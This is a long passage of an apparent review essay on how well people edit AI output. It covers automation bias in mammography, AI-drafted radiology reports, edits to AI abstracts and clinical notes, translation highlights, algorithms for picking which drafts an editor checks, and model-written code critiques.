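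The AI had also missed 14 of the test's 40 cancers (35%), a far higher share than a reader would normally meet. Google's AI, a different system, missed about 9% of the cancers that British screening had found. If readers lost 32 points of sensitivity on 9% of cancers, they would lose about three points overall, which an AI could offset by helping them find slightly more of the other 91%. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience of working with AI, so they may not have learned when to doubt it.

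Other experiments have found that wrong advice can mislead readers in both directions, particularly inexperienced ones. Sánchez describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion with advice from a sham "AI". Its ratings were correct for the first ten cases, to win the readers' trust, then wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Reader's experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
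|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without advice, so part of the gap may come from correct ratings helping them.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the blood vessels of the brain, with and without AI. When the AI marked a normal vessel, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings with or without the AI. Each of these figures comes from only 30 readings.

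The Strasbourg radiologists were more sceptical of the AI than of each other, which seems to contradict this. But they had received a summary of the AI's performance and common mistakes before they began, and they saw many obvious false alarms, whereas the readers in the 2023 study had just watched the AI get ten cases in a row right. People probably adjust their trust to what they have seen, so an AI with few visible errors may be the hardest to correct.

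Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* cites a study, published a week after the eye-tracking paper, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. This is compatible with the eye-tracking result, and neither shows that AI makes radiologists worse overall. Less skilled readers have more to gain from an AI's correct marks, but any reader may miss more of the cancers it leaves unmarked. In the London and Grampian designs, the first human reader decided without seeing the AI's opinion, which limits this risk.

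Developers are also trying to warn readers when an AI's reading is unreliable. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports on one such system, presented at a radiology conference in late 2026. It had a sensitivity of 93%, and when it indicated no cancer, it was right 94.6% of the time. In ordinary screening, that second figure is above 99% because so few women have cancer, so the test set probably contained many more cancers than usual. Both figures measure accuracy, and showing that the warnings reduce automation bias would require comparing readers with and without them.

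### Reports that an AI has drafted

A written report gives the editor more to check than a yes-or-no decision does. A chest X-ray report covers the lungs, heart, bones and any tubes, and compares them with earlier images. The AI's draft can mention a problem that isn't there, omit a real one, or place one on the wrong side of the body.

In an early experiment, reported in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) simulated AI drafts by having GPT-4 insert findings from radiologists' reports into a standard template for chest CT scans. GPT-4 also planted one to three errors in half the drafts. A radiologist and two trainees then reported on 20 scans, editing a draft for half of them and a template describing a normal chest for the other half.

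The drafts cut the median time from 573 seconds to 435. The final reports contained about eight clinically significant errors in 30 reports that began as drafts, and 11 in 29 that began as templates. This difference could easily be due to chance. One of the three readers took longer on average with the drafts. Several of the researchers worked for a company that develops radiology AI.

The experiment doesn't show how often radiologists corrected the planted errors, because Acosta and colleagues counted all the errors in the finished reports without separating the planted ones from the rest. The drafts also had an unrealistic advantage, since their correct findings came from a radiologist who had already read the scan.

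Planted errors are an imprecise way to test editors. *RadMatch* (2026) describes a test set of reports containing errors meant to be clinically significant, but radiologists who reviewed the reports judged 71% of the invented findings to be insignificant. An editor who leaves a planted error alone may therefore have reasonably decided that it would not affect the patient.

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied radiologists at Northwestern University's hospitals who used AI drafts to report real patients' X-rays. They compared 11,980 X-rays reported with a draft to the same number reported before the system was introduced. The average time fell from 189 seconds to 160, or by 15.5%. Radiologists who didn't use the drafts got no faster over the same period, so a general improvement in speed is unlikely to explain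 the difference.

Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which ones had started as drafts. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or writing quality. The hospitals later issued corrections to 17 of the drafted reports and 16 of the earlier ones, but corrections, like reverts in software, are a weak measure of quality.

Radiologists rewrote the drafts quite heavily. For a typical chest X-ray, the number of words they changed was 31% of the draft's length, compared with 63% for other parts of the body. The time saved did not differ significantly between the two. Apparently, either a draft can be useful even when the radiologist replaces most of its wording, or much of the rewriting is quick and doesn't matter.

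The study was not randomised. Radiologists brought up a draft by choosing a template, so they may have used it more often on simpler X-rays. Nobody rated the unedited drafts, so the study can't show whether the edits improved them.

One part of the study does show what an editor might have to catch. The researchers used the AI's drafts to look for urgent, unexpected cases of pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung. The radiologists' final reports contained 33 such cases, and the AI had identified 24. In the other nine, the draft reported no significant pneumothorax. A radiologist who signed one of those drafts unchanged would have missed the condition. Because the final reports served as the answer key, the count leaves out any case that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

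A newer study, *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, found that reports were better when radiologists edited AI drafts. For each patient's X-ray, one junior radiologist edited an AI draft and another independently wrote a report without one. The edited drafts scored 4.36 for quality and 4.30 for agreement, compared with 4.12 and 4.14 for the reports written alone. Junior radiologists have more to learn from a draft than senior ones do, which may be why the Northwestern study found no such gain. A senior radiologist checked and revised every report before it was used, so the difference would have affected patients less.

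Unedited AI drafts have become nearly as good as radiologists' own reports, at least for chest X-rays. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists judged each report and found at least one incorrect sentence in 12.3% of the AI's reports and 11.0% of the human ones. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a larger study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of unedited AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. The AI's reports had slightly more false findings and missed findings.

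These small gaps leave less room for editing to help. None of these studies measured repair and damage rates for drafted reports, but the rates from Strasbourg allow a rough estimate. If 12.3% of drafts contained an error, and radiologists fixed 48% of those but introduced errors into 5% of the rest, the share of reports without an error would rise by only about 1.5 percentage points. If they introduced errors into only 2%, it would rise by about four points.

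## People revising AI-written prose

People who revise AI-written abstracts, clinical notes and letters mostly correct facts, add context, cut material and change the voice. Correcting facts and adding context have the clearest value, as long as the editor notices what is wrong or missing. Cutting mainly saves readers' time, which studies rarely measure. The evidence for changing the voice comes mostly from professional writers.

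### A mock conference for scientific abstracts

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), Hazra, Majumder and colleagues had GPT-4o write a second abstract for each of 45 computer science papers from 2024. They paid 297 people with a background in computing, most of them students, to edit three abstracts each. Some people edited the published abstracts and others the AI versions. The researchers told about half of each group where the text came from, and offered everyone a bonus if reviewers accepted the result.

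Three reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published one, without knowing whether the editor had started from human-written or AI-written text. They scored it from 0 (worse than the published abstract) to 100 (better), with 50 meaning equally good. To be accepted, an abstract needed scores above 50 from at least two reviewers.

| Text given to the editor | Average number of characters changed | Accepted |
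|---|---|---|
| Human, source not disclosed | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human, source disclosed | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI, source not disclosed | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI, source disclosed | 211 | 77.3% |

None of the differences in acceptance was statistically significant, so people who started from an AI draft did about as well as people who started from a published abstract. The experiment can't show whether their edits helped, because the reviewers never saw the unedited AI abstracts.

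Another problem with the scoring rule is that an unchanged published abstract should score 50 and count as a rejection, because it is identical to the text it is compared with. Editors of human abstracts therefore had to change something to have a fair chance of acceptance. Hazra and colleagues found that reviewers were more likely to accept abstracts with more edits, which the rule may partly explain.

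Telling people that a human had written the abstract made them change it less. When people were told that an AI had written it, they also changed fewer characters, and acceptance rose from 70.6% to 77.3%, but both differences were small enough to be chance. If the rise in acceptance is real, it may be because these people chose better edits, since they didn't edit more.

When editors didn't know whether AI had written an abstract, those with doctorates changed AI abstracts more than human ones, while those with lower degrees changed the human ones more. On average, editors rated the AI abstracts as more readable, and they made fewer changes to text they found readable. The less experienced editors may have mistaken smooth wording for quality, as the translation students seem to have done with the idiomatic French draft.

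### Why weak passages improve and strong ones get worse

Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, used keystroke records from the same experiment to see how people edited the text. They dropped 22 sessions in which the editor seemed to have used AI, which left 869 logs covering 45 pairs of human and AI abstracts. They grouped about 236,000 edits into 3,941 bursts, each a run of changes in one place. They then used software to score the text before and after each burst on five measures.

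| Measure | Examples of what raises the score |
|---|---|
| Agency | Subjects that name whoever is acting, and few passive verbs |
| Economy | Few abstract nouns, long strings of nouns or filler words |
| Structure | A subject and verb that come early and close together |
| Coherence | Neighbouring sentences that share a subject or repeat key words |
| Framing | Words such as "but" or "however" that signal a problem, and a well-placed main claim |

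Before editing, the AI abstracts scored higher than the human ones on agency and structure but lower on coherence. All three differences remained after editing but were somewhat smaller. The coherence gap, for instance, shrank from 0.25 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is about one standard deviation.

Individual passages changed by much more than these averages. The next table shows the average effect of the two most useful kinds of edit on passages that started in the weakest and strongest quarters for each measure.

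| Measure | Replacing words, weakest quarter | Replacing words, strongest quarter | Cutting, weakest quarter | Cutting, strongest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | +0.47 | −0.43 | +0.42 | −0.33 |
| Economy | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.43 | −0.27 |
| Structure | +0.49 | −0.30 | +0.55 | −0.35 |
| Coherence | +0.48 | −0.33 | +0.14 | −0.11 |
| Framing | +0.31 | −0.38 | +0.07 | −0.18 |

Da Silva and colleagues conclude that people repair the weakest writing and tend to harm the best. But edits made with no skill could produce much the same results, because almost any change to a passage with an extreme score tends to move the score closer to the average, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

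If a five-sentence passage has no passive verbs, rewriting one sentence can't reduce the number of passive sentences, and if all five are passive, it can't increase that number. Replacing sentences with random ones from other abstracts would therefore also improve the weakest passages and worsen the strongest.

Regression to the mean alone should produce roughly equal gains and losses, and they are nearly equal. Across the five measures, replacing words raised the weakest quarter by an average of 0.41 and lowered the strongest quarter by 0.36. Cutting raised the weakest by 0.32 and lowered the strongest by 0.25. Regression could account for most of these changes, and the editors' skill could explain why the gains were slightly larger than the losses. This comparison is rough, because some measures have more room to move in one direction than the other. But the overall scores are also consistent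 with this explanation. Editing made the AI abstracts slightly better on economy and slightly worse on agency, and nothing else changed significantly.

A real improvement should raise low-scoring abstracts by more than it lowers high-scoring ones. Da Silva and colleagues also gave language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, a description of what scores well on the five measures and had them edit the abstracts. Abstracts that started in the lower half for agency rose by 34 percentile points, while those in the upper half fell by only 4. Regression to the mean alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. On coherence, the lower half rose by 10 points and the upper half fell by 14, which again looks like regression. Even the gain in agency shows only that the models could follow a description of the scoring system, and readers may not have preferred the edited abstracts.

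Da Silva and colleagues could test the human editors more directly with their existing data. About ten people edited each abstract, so the researchers could check whether different people picked the same weak passages. They could also compare the real edits with random replacements of the same length.

Measures like these also leave out most of what matters in an abstract. If an editor changed "doubled the system's speed" to "halved the system's speed", the scores would stay the same. Adding "however" might raise them, but removing a claim that the paper doesn't support would not. Some of the edits that lowered the scores of strong passages could have been improvements, such as adding a clumsy but necessary sentence about the method's limits.

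People with a master's degree or higher restructured AI abstracts less and replaced words more when they were told the source. Restructuring fell from 38% to 22% of their editing bursts, while word replacement rose from 23% to 41%. Learning that a person had written the abstract had the opposite effect. Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to a stigma against AI writing. The switch may not have been a mistake, because replacing words improved weak passages more than restructuring did.

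### Wrong facts in fluent text

Human review works very well when errors are obvious. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, which implies that reviewers fixed at least 88% of them. A misrecognized word often makes no sense in its sentence, so a reader notices it. Omissions are harder to find, according to the same paper, and the translation studies also suggest this.

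Language models make errors that read much more naturally. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) had primary care physicians work from AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error.

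These physicians missed two-thirds of the bad drafts, so their repair rate was about a third. If they also spoiled 5% of the good drafts, the break-even error rate would be 13%. It would drop to about 1.5% if the errors they fixed were ten times as harmful as the ones they introduced. That difference is plausible because a missed drug interaction can injure a patient, while most careless rewording does little harm.

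### Context that the draft lacked

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, a second edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and a third could change the draft only by giving the model instructions.

| | From scratch | Direct editing | Instructing the model |
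|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average length | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Drafts that the doctor changed | – | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |

Two other doctors rated each answer without knowing how it had been produced. They judged both kinds of AI-assisted answer to be more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than the answers written from scratch. This doesn't show that the edits helped. In the direct-editing condition, doctors left 110 of the 144 drafts unchanged, so the ratings mostly measure the quality of GPT-4o's drafts. Those drafts also rated better because the answers written from scratch were so short. In one, a doctor told a patient who asked about rest after surgery only that complete bed rest was not recommended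 and that normal activities could resume.

The doctors saved time only on drafts they left unchanged, spending about 21 seconds on each. Editing a draft directly took about as long as writing a new answer, and instructing the model to revise it took even longer. Doctors needed 134 instructions to revise 51 answers, and the model sometimes deleted the wrong sentence. It did keep the grammar consistent, while direct editing left nine answers with informal phrasing or mistakes in grammar or punctuation.

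Some edits corrected errors. GPT-4o answered no when asked whether surgeons put a needle in the eye, and a doctor changed the answer to say that some steps use needles. Many other edits added local knowledge. GPT-4o's instructions hadn't mentioned that the patients were in India, so its answers gave costs in dollars and named an operation that is less common there. Doctors changed the currency and the operation, and one added a warning to avoid sunlight and dusty places. Another corrected advice to fast for six hours, because cataract patients usually have a local anaesthetic and need to fast for only two.

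These are among the most useful edits in the study, but many would have been unnecessary if the prompt had described the hospital and its patients. They would also make poor training data unless the prompt included that background.

The doctors didn't make every change they could have. One surgeon normally tells patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left a draft's recommendation of one week unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". Sharma and colleagues see this as automation bias. If one week is safe, it may also have been sensible to leave the draft alone. A colleague pointed out that a hospital would want all its surgeons to give the same advice, and an agreed guideline would have settled whether the draft needed changing.

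Doctors also know how confident they are in a diagnosis, but they may not say so during an appointment. *Ambient AI*, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, may therefore miss it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared drafts with final notes for 62,811 sections. Where clinicians had reworded a sentence, they added words of uncertainty to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all such words from 3,135. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly".

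If the doctor was less sure than the draft implied, such an edit corrects a mistake that only the doctor could have spotted. But doctors may also add these words to protect themselves legally. The reworded text was also about 40% longer than the original, which could by itself explain some of the increase in these words. Zhou and colleagues did not check whether the extra caution was justified.

### Replies to real patients

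The surgeons' questions were general, such as whether a patient can swim after surgery. A reply to a particular patient may depend on their test results, other illnesses and earlier conversations. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world trials needed to edit nearly all AI drafts before sending them. The trials showed no consistent time savings, though many clinicians felt that the drafts had reduced their workload.

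*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies. Physicians with access to AI drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and they sent longer messages. A draft adds reading time, so it saves time overall only if it reduces writing time by more.

Clinicians often ignore the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of them. The system also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, which made up 80% of the total. Better prompts raised use from 12% to 20%.

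Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a larger analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers built a tool to compare AI replies with real ones, and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing a reply themselves. "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one," said Sarah Preum, one of the researchers. The eye surgeons took about as long to edit a draft as to write from scratch, even for simple questions.

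### Cutting long notes

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a Google system called g-AMIE in 60 simulated consultations. The system interviewed patients, played by actors, over text without giving medical advice. It then drafted a message to the patient and a clinical note with a diagnosis and a plan. An experienced primary care physician edited both drafts and decided whether to send the message. Other physicians rated the original and edited notes.

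Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career doctors did the same interviews and wrote their own drafts, and the overseeing physicians didn't know who had written which. The physicians often edited g-AMIE's drafts, and they saw a clinically significant reason to change half of its treatment plans. Many of their edits shortened the notes, for instance by deleting g-AMIE's reasons for choosing a diagnosis. In other edits, they added tests or sent the patient for more urgent care.

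The raters found no statistically significant improvement in quality of care measures, including how appropriate the diagnoses and plans were. The edits may even have made the diagnoses worse overall, since they improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about four of the 60 scenarios and worsened them in 13.

| Author of the draft | Leading diagnosis correct | Scenarios in which edits improved the diagnoses |
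|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 82% | 7% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63% | 17% |
| Early-career doctors | 53% | 20% |

Edits helped least often where the diagnoses were best, as the break-even formula predicts. But the raters may have marked some notes down only because the explanation of the diagnosis was gone. Vedadi and colleagues suggest the overseeing physicians and the raters also had different readers in mind, since a note may be for the patient, the next doctor and the billing department. With only 60 scenarios, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

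The overseeing physicians did consistently correct details that g-AMIE had invented, which appeared about as often as the human interviewers misremembered something. That is a much better result than in the experiment by Biro and colleagues. One likely reason is that the physicians had the full transcript next to the note, so they could look up what the patient had said. The finding that they consistently corrected invented details comes from reading through the edits, however, and Vedadi and colleagues don't report a repair rate.

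Shortening a note can be worthwhile even when raters see no improvement, because several people may have to read it. If a doctor spends one minute cutting a note and each later reader saves 15 seconds, four readers make up the time. Vedadi and colleagues mention hospitals that have tried to shorten notes to reduce burnout, and evidence that short notes may contain more of the relevant information. They also found that checking g-AMIE's long notes took slightly longer than checking the human ones. Patients, however, may prefer longer notes.

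Ratings for accuracy and completeness can't measure the benefit of shortening a note, since cutting text never makes a note more complete. A better test would be to give doctors who don't know the patient either the long or the short version, time them, and see whether they find a drug allergy or choose the right next step.

Clinicians also cut heavily when editing real notes. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with final versions for 71,173 sections of notes at a Californian health system. Everyday medical terms fell by 28% and technical ones by 29%, which suggests that clinicians were mainly removing text. They translated only about 1% of the everyday terms that disappeared directly into medical language, such as "high blood pressure" to "hypertension".

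Cho and colleagues did not measure whether the final notes were better. Clinicians differed widely in how many everyday terms they removed. Of the 207 with enough notes to compare, 28 removed about eight times as many as the typical clinician, and four removed none. Patients' needs presumably don't vary that much between clinicians, so personal taste probably explains part of the difference. The right term also depends on the reader. "Hypertension" suits another doctor, but many patients now read their own notes and may find "high blood pressure" clearer.

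Cutting was the most common kind of edit among the eye surgeons too. They made 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections and nine changes of wording. They almost always removed closing lines such as "consult your doctor", which are little use in a message from the patient's own doctor. The surgeons believed that patients want short, direct answers, but Sharma and colleagues did not ask any patients whether this was true.

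### Voice and creative quality

An accurate draft can still have the wrong tone. The eye surgeons found GPT-4o's answers too formal, and some rewrote them to sound more natural. Some liked the consistency of the AI's wording, while others wanted to adapt each answer to the patient. One said he would talk about swimming in a well with a rural patient and in a pool with a city patient. In the study by Tai-Seale and colleagues, physicians changed the substance of the drafts but kept the pleasantries. Keeping them may have made the replies warmer, though some physicians found the tone overly nice.

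Professional writers change much more. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2025), Chakrabarty and colleagues hired them to edit 1,057 paragraphs written by language models. The writers largely agreed on what was wrong, and the researchers sorted the faults into seven types, including clichés and unnecessary explanation. According to a summary by Da Silva and colleagues, one finding was that AI text needs broadly the same kinds of edits as human text, but many more of them.

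An invented example shows what such an edit can involve. Suppose a model writes this:

> A wave of bittersweet emotion washed over her as she read the letter, a painful reminder of everything she had lost.

A writer might change it to:

> She read the letter twice and put it in the drawer with the unpaid bills.

The new sentence removes a cliché and an explanation, but it also adds a drawer and some bills that weren't in the draft. An editor can invent such details in fiction, but doing so in a clinical note or a scientific abstract would introduce errors.

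Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared edited paragraphs with unedited ones, which most studies of prose don't do. Expert readers largely preferred the paragraphs that other experts had edited. This is good evidence that skilled writers can improve the style of AI prose, at least for the models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though prose from newer models may need less editing.

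Less thorough editing usually leaves the draft's voice in place. Hazra and colleagues ran the edited AI abstracts through Pangram, an AI-writing detector, which still classified 82% as AI-written when the editors hadn't known the source and 77% when they had. These figures don't measure quality, but they fit the evidence from translation that a finished text keeps many features of its draft.

Keeping those features can make writing less effective when the aim is to stand out. In *Large Language Model in Creative Work* (2024), Chen and Chan had experts and non-experts write advertisements, and measured quality by how many people clicked on them on social media. Some participants worked alone. Others started from a language model's draft, or wrote their own and asked the model for feedback.

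Experts who started from the model's text wrote worse advertisements than experts who worked alone. An analysis of the wording suggested that they had anchored on the draft. Their edits may still have improved the model's text, since the comparison was with human work and not with the unedited drafts. The model was also far weaker than today's models, and a better draft might do less harm. Non-experts did not benefit significantly from starting with the model's text, but they wrote better advertisements when they wrote the first version themselves and the model commented on it.

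## Choosing which outputs an editor sees, and in what form

An editor who repairs half of the wrong drafts and spoils 5% of the right ones introduces more errors than they fix when only 5% of the drafts are wrong. The same editor can be useful if someone first picks out the drafts most likely to contain an error. Suppose a filter selects 100 of 1,000 translated instructions, and those 100 contain 30 of the 50 errors. The editor repairs 15 errors and introduces three or four, so the overall error rate falls from 5% to about 3.9%. The other 20 errors go unreviewed.

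### Predicting which drafts an editor would change

Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, work out the best way to choose which drafts an editor sees. They start from the *edit probability*, the chance that the editor would change a given draft. They then minimize the share of skipped drafts that the editor would have changed, while keeping both needless checks and the editor's total time within set limits.

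They prove that the best policy sends a draft to the editor when

> edit probability > α + β × cost of checking

The proof in effect assigns a penalty, α, to each needless check and another, β, to each minute of the editor's time. Once these penalties are fixed, the decision about one draft no longer depends on the others. The penalty α rises as the limit on needless checks gets stricter, and β rises as the editor's time gets scarcer. If the editor has time to spare, β is zero.

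Take three passages from a medicine leaflet, with α at 20% and β at 5 percentage points per minute:

| Draft | Edit probability | Time to check | Threshold | Sent to the editor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosage instruction | 40% | 1 minute | 25% | Yes |
| Storage advice | 15% | 1 minute | 25% | No |
| Full list of side effects | 60% | 10 minutes | 70% | No |

The list of side effects is the most likely to need a change, but in ten minutes the editor could check ten dosage instructions and expect to change four. With β at zero, the threshold would be 20% for every draft, so the list would go to the editor too. The expected share of needless checks would fall from 60% to 50%, and the expected share of skipped drafts that needed a change from 37.5% to 15%.

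The rule gives every edit the same weight, so restoring a missing "not" counts no more than adding a comma. A hospital would want to give more weight to passages where an error could hurt someone.

### Learning the probabilities

In practice, nobody knows the edit probabilities in advance, and the outcome is known only for drafts the editor checks. Mirrokni and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that works through drafts in batches. After each batch, it raises α if the editor left too many drafts unchanged and lowers it if the editor left few. It sets β just high enough to stay within the budget and uses the editor's decisions to improve its estimates.

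The algorithm never exceeds the budget, and the average share of needless checks stays within the limit plus a margin that shrinks over time (4.4 percentage points in the main experiments). This guarantee would hold even if the estimates were random or the algorithm sent nothing, and it doesn't cover missed edits. A draft type that the algorithm wrongly rates as safe could go unchecked for a long time, so sending the editor a few drafts at random would be sensible.

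In the main experiments, Llama 3.3, an old open model, answered questions from four benchmarks. Answers arrived in batches of ten, and the editor could check up to five per batch. The researchers compared a small learned predictor with asking Llama which of its answers needed correcting.

| Benchmark | Answers that were wrong | Wrong answers found: predictor | Wrong answers found: Llama | Sent answers that were wrong: predictor | Sent answers that were wrong: Llama |
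|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 27% | 78% | 62% | 47% | 44% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47% | 70% | 24% | 66% | 47% |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 56% | 41% | 22% | 75% | 75% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 46% | 64% | 31% | 59% | 45% |

On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the answers Llama picked were wrong about as often as its answers overall, so picking at random would have worked about as well. On PopQA, the two methods were equally accurate, and the predictor found more errors because it sent more answers.

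The predictor may look better here than it would in practice. The researchers drew 2,500 answers, with repeats, from a fixed pool. MATH-500 has only 500 problems, so each came up about five times on average, and the predictor could have partly learned to recognise individual problems.

### Why a likely edit may not be a useful one

Mirrokni and colleagues assume that the editor is more capable than the model. Their experiments had no working editor, and they counted an answer as needing an edit if it was wrong according to the benchmark. A person who checked 200 of the answers agreed with these labels 96.5% of the time, but could see the correct answers.

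Real editors also change correct text. When students edited the idiomatic French newspaper translation, fewer than a fifth of their changes fully fixed an error. A predictor trained on those edits would mostly predict which passages students tend to change.

Like the new rule, the earlier break-even error rate, (f·D + c)/(r·B + f·D), has a fixed part and a part that grows with the cost of checking, c. But it applies to the probability that a draft is wrong, which equals the probability of an edit only if the editor changes every wrong draft and no correct ones. An ordinary editor makes some mistakes, so a company should train its predictor on confirmed errors, or at least have someone check a sample of the edits.

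### Highlighting possible errors

Once a draft reaches the editor, software can mark the words most likely to be wrong. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested such highlights in a study with 42 professional translators. In the main task, 24 of them post-edited the same medical abstracts and social media posts, half into Italian and half into Dutch. For each language, three translators worked without highlights and three worked with each of three kinds:

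- words that at least two of three other professionals had changed
- words the translation system had been uncertain about
- words marked by a model trained to detect translation errors

Other translators then marked the remaining errors in a sample of 148 segments. These are the average totals per translator, with minor and major errors added together:

| | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited machine draft | 150 | 134 |
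| Edited without highlights | 98 | 101 |
| Highlights from other professionals' edits | 44 | 120 |
| Highlights from the system's uncertainty | 119 | 84 |
| Highlights from the error-detecting model | 99 | 134 |

Highlights based on other professionals' edits more than halved the remaining errors in Italian, but in Dutch, translators with the highlights left more errors than those without. Each group had three people, so much of this could come from differences between individual translators.

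The highlights also seemed to affect how much people edited. Italian translators changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them. Dutch translators changed 14% without highlights and 9% to 11% with them. To check whether the highlights had merely prompted unnecessary edits, Sarti and colleagues compared them with the edits of translators who never saw them. Those translators were still about two to six times as likely to change passages highlighted for others as passages that weren't, so the highlights did tend to mark passages worth editing.

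No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Two-thirds of the translators were slower with highlights on the medical texts than in their own later work without them, and two-thirds were faster with highlights on the social media posts, possibly because translators have to look up a highlighted medical term but can fix an awkward phrase in a post at once. Marks may slow radiologists too. AuntMinnie reports that in the eye-tracking study of mammograms, cases with four or more AI marks took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none, although the marked cases may simply have been harder.

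### Suggesting a correction

A highlight doesn't explain what is wrong. *Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding a suggested correction helps. Eight professionals post-edited Dutch machine translations of eight 200-word English texts, two in each of four conditions: no help, highlights from an error-detecting model, highlights on the words that a language model would change, and the same highlights with the language model's suggested wording.

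Neither speed (p = 0.532) nor quality (p = 0.646) differed significantly between the conditions. With eight translators and one person rating quality, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The translators accepted 49% of the suggestions on average, with a range of 27% to 77%.

Highlights did help with serious mistakes. Each text contained two planted critical errors, such as a wrong negation or an omission. Translators fixed 62.5% of these errors without help, 91% with either kind of highlight and 84% with suggestions. In *QE4PE*, which had 13 planted errors, translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of them than translators without.

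The 91% is too high for real use, however, because the error-detecting model found only 11 of the 16 planted errors. The researchers highlighted the other five by hand. If translators fixed 91% of the errors the model highlighted and 62.5% of those it missed, they would fix about 82% overall. They might do worse if they relied on the highlights and read the unmarked text less carefully, as radiologists seem to have done when an AI left cancers unmarked.

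The measurements did not support what most of the translators believed. Five of the eight said highlights made no difference to the errors they found, and six thought suggestions made them faster. Translators in *QE4PE* also said that highlights did not help them find errors they would otherwise have missed. A company that relied on a satisfaction survey would probably keep the suggestions and drop the highlights, even though the highlights were at least as good at exposing dangerous errors.

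### Model-written critiques of code

In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques of code, which describe possible problems in words. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded what they had changed. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

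CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the models also reported bugs that did not exist and flagged trivial issues, and longer critiques contained more of both.

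In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), some contractors edited critiques written by CriticGPT. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and contained fewer invented ones, so the edits helped mainly by removing false alarms. People with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time.

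Current models raise far fewer false alarms, at least on short programs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) studied models that reject correct code, and Farrag's *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) repeated the work with six newer models. When the prompt asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, the models in the original study rejected an average of 60.7% of the programs labelled correct, while the newer models rejected 20.3%.

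Many of those labels were wrong. One benchmark's test code defined its checks but never ran them. With corrected labels, the newer models rejected 5.9% of correct programs and accepted 0.8% of buggy ones. When they gave only a verdict, they rejected 3.7% of correct programs and accepted 1.0% of buggy ones.

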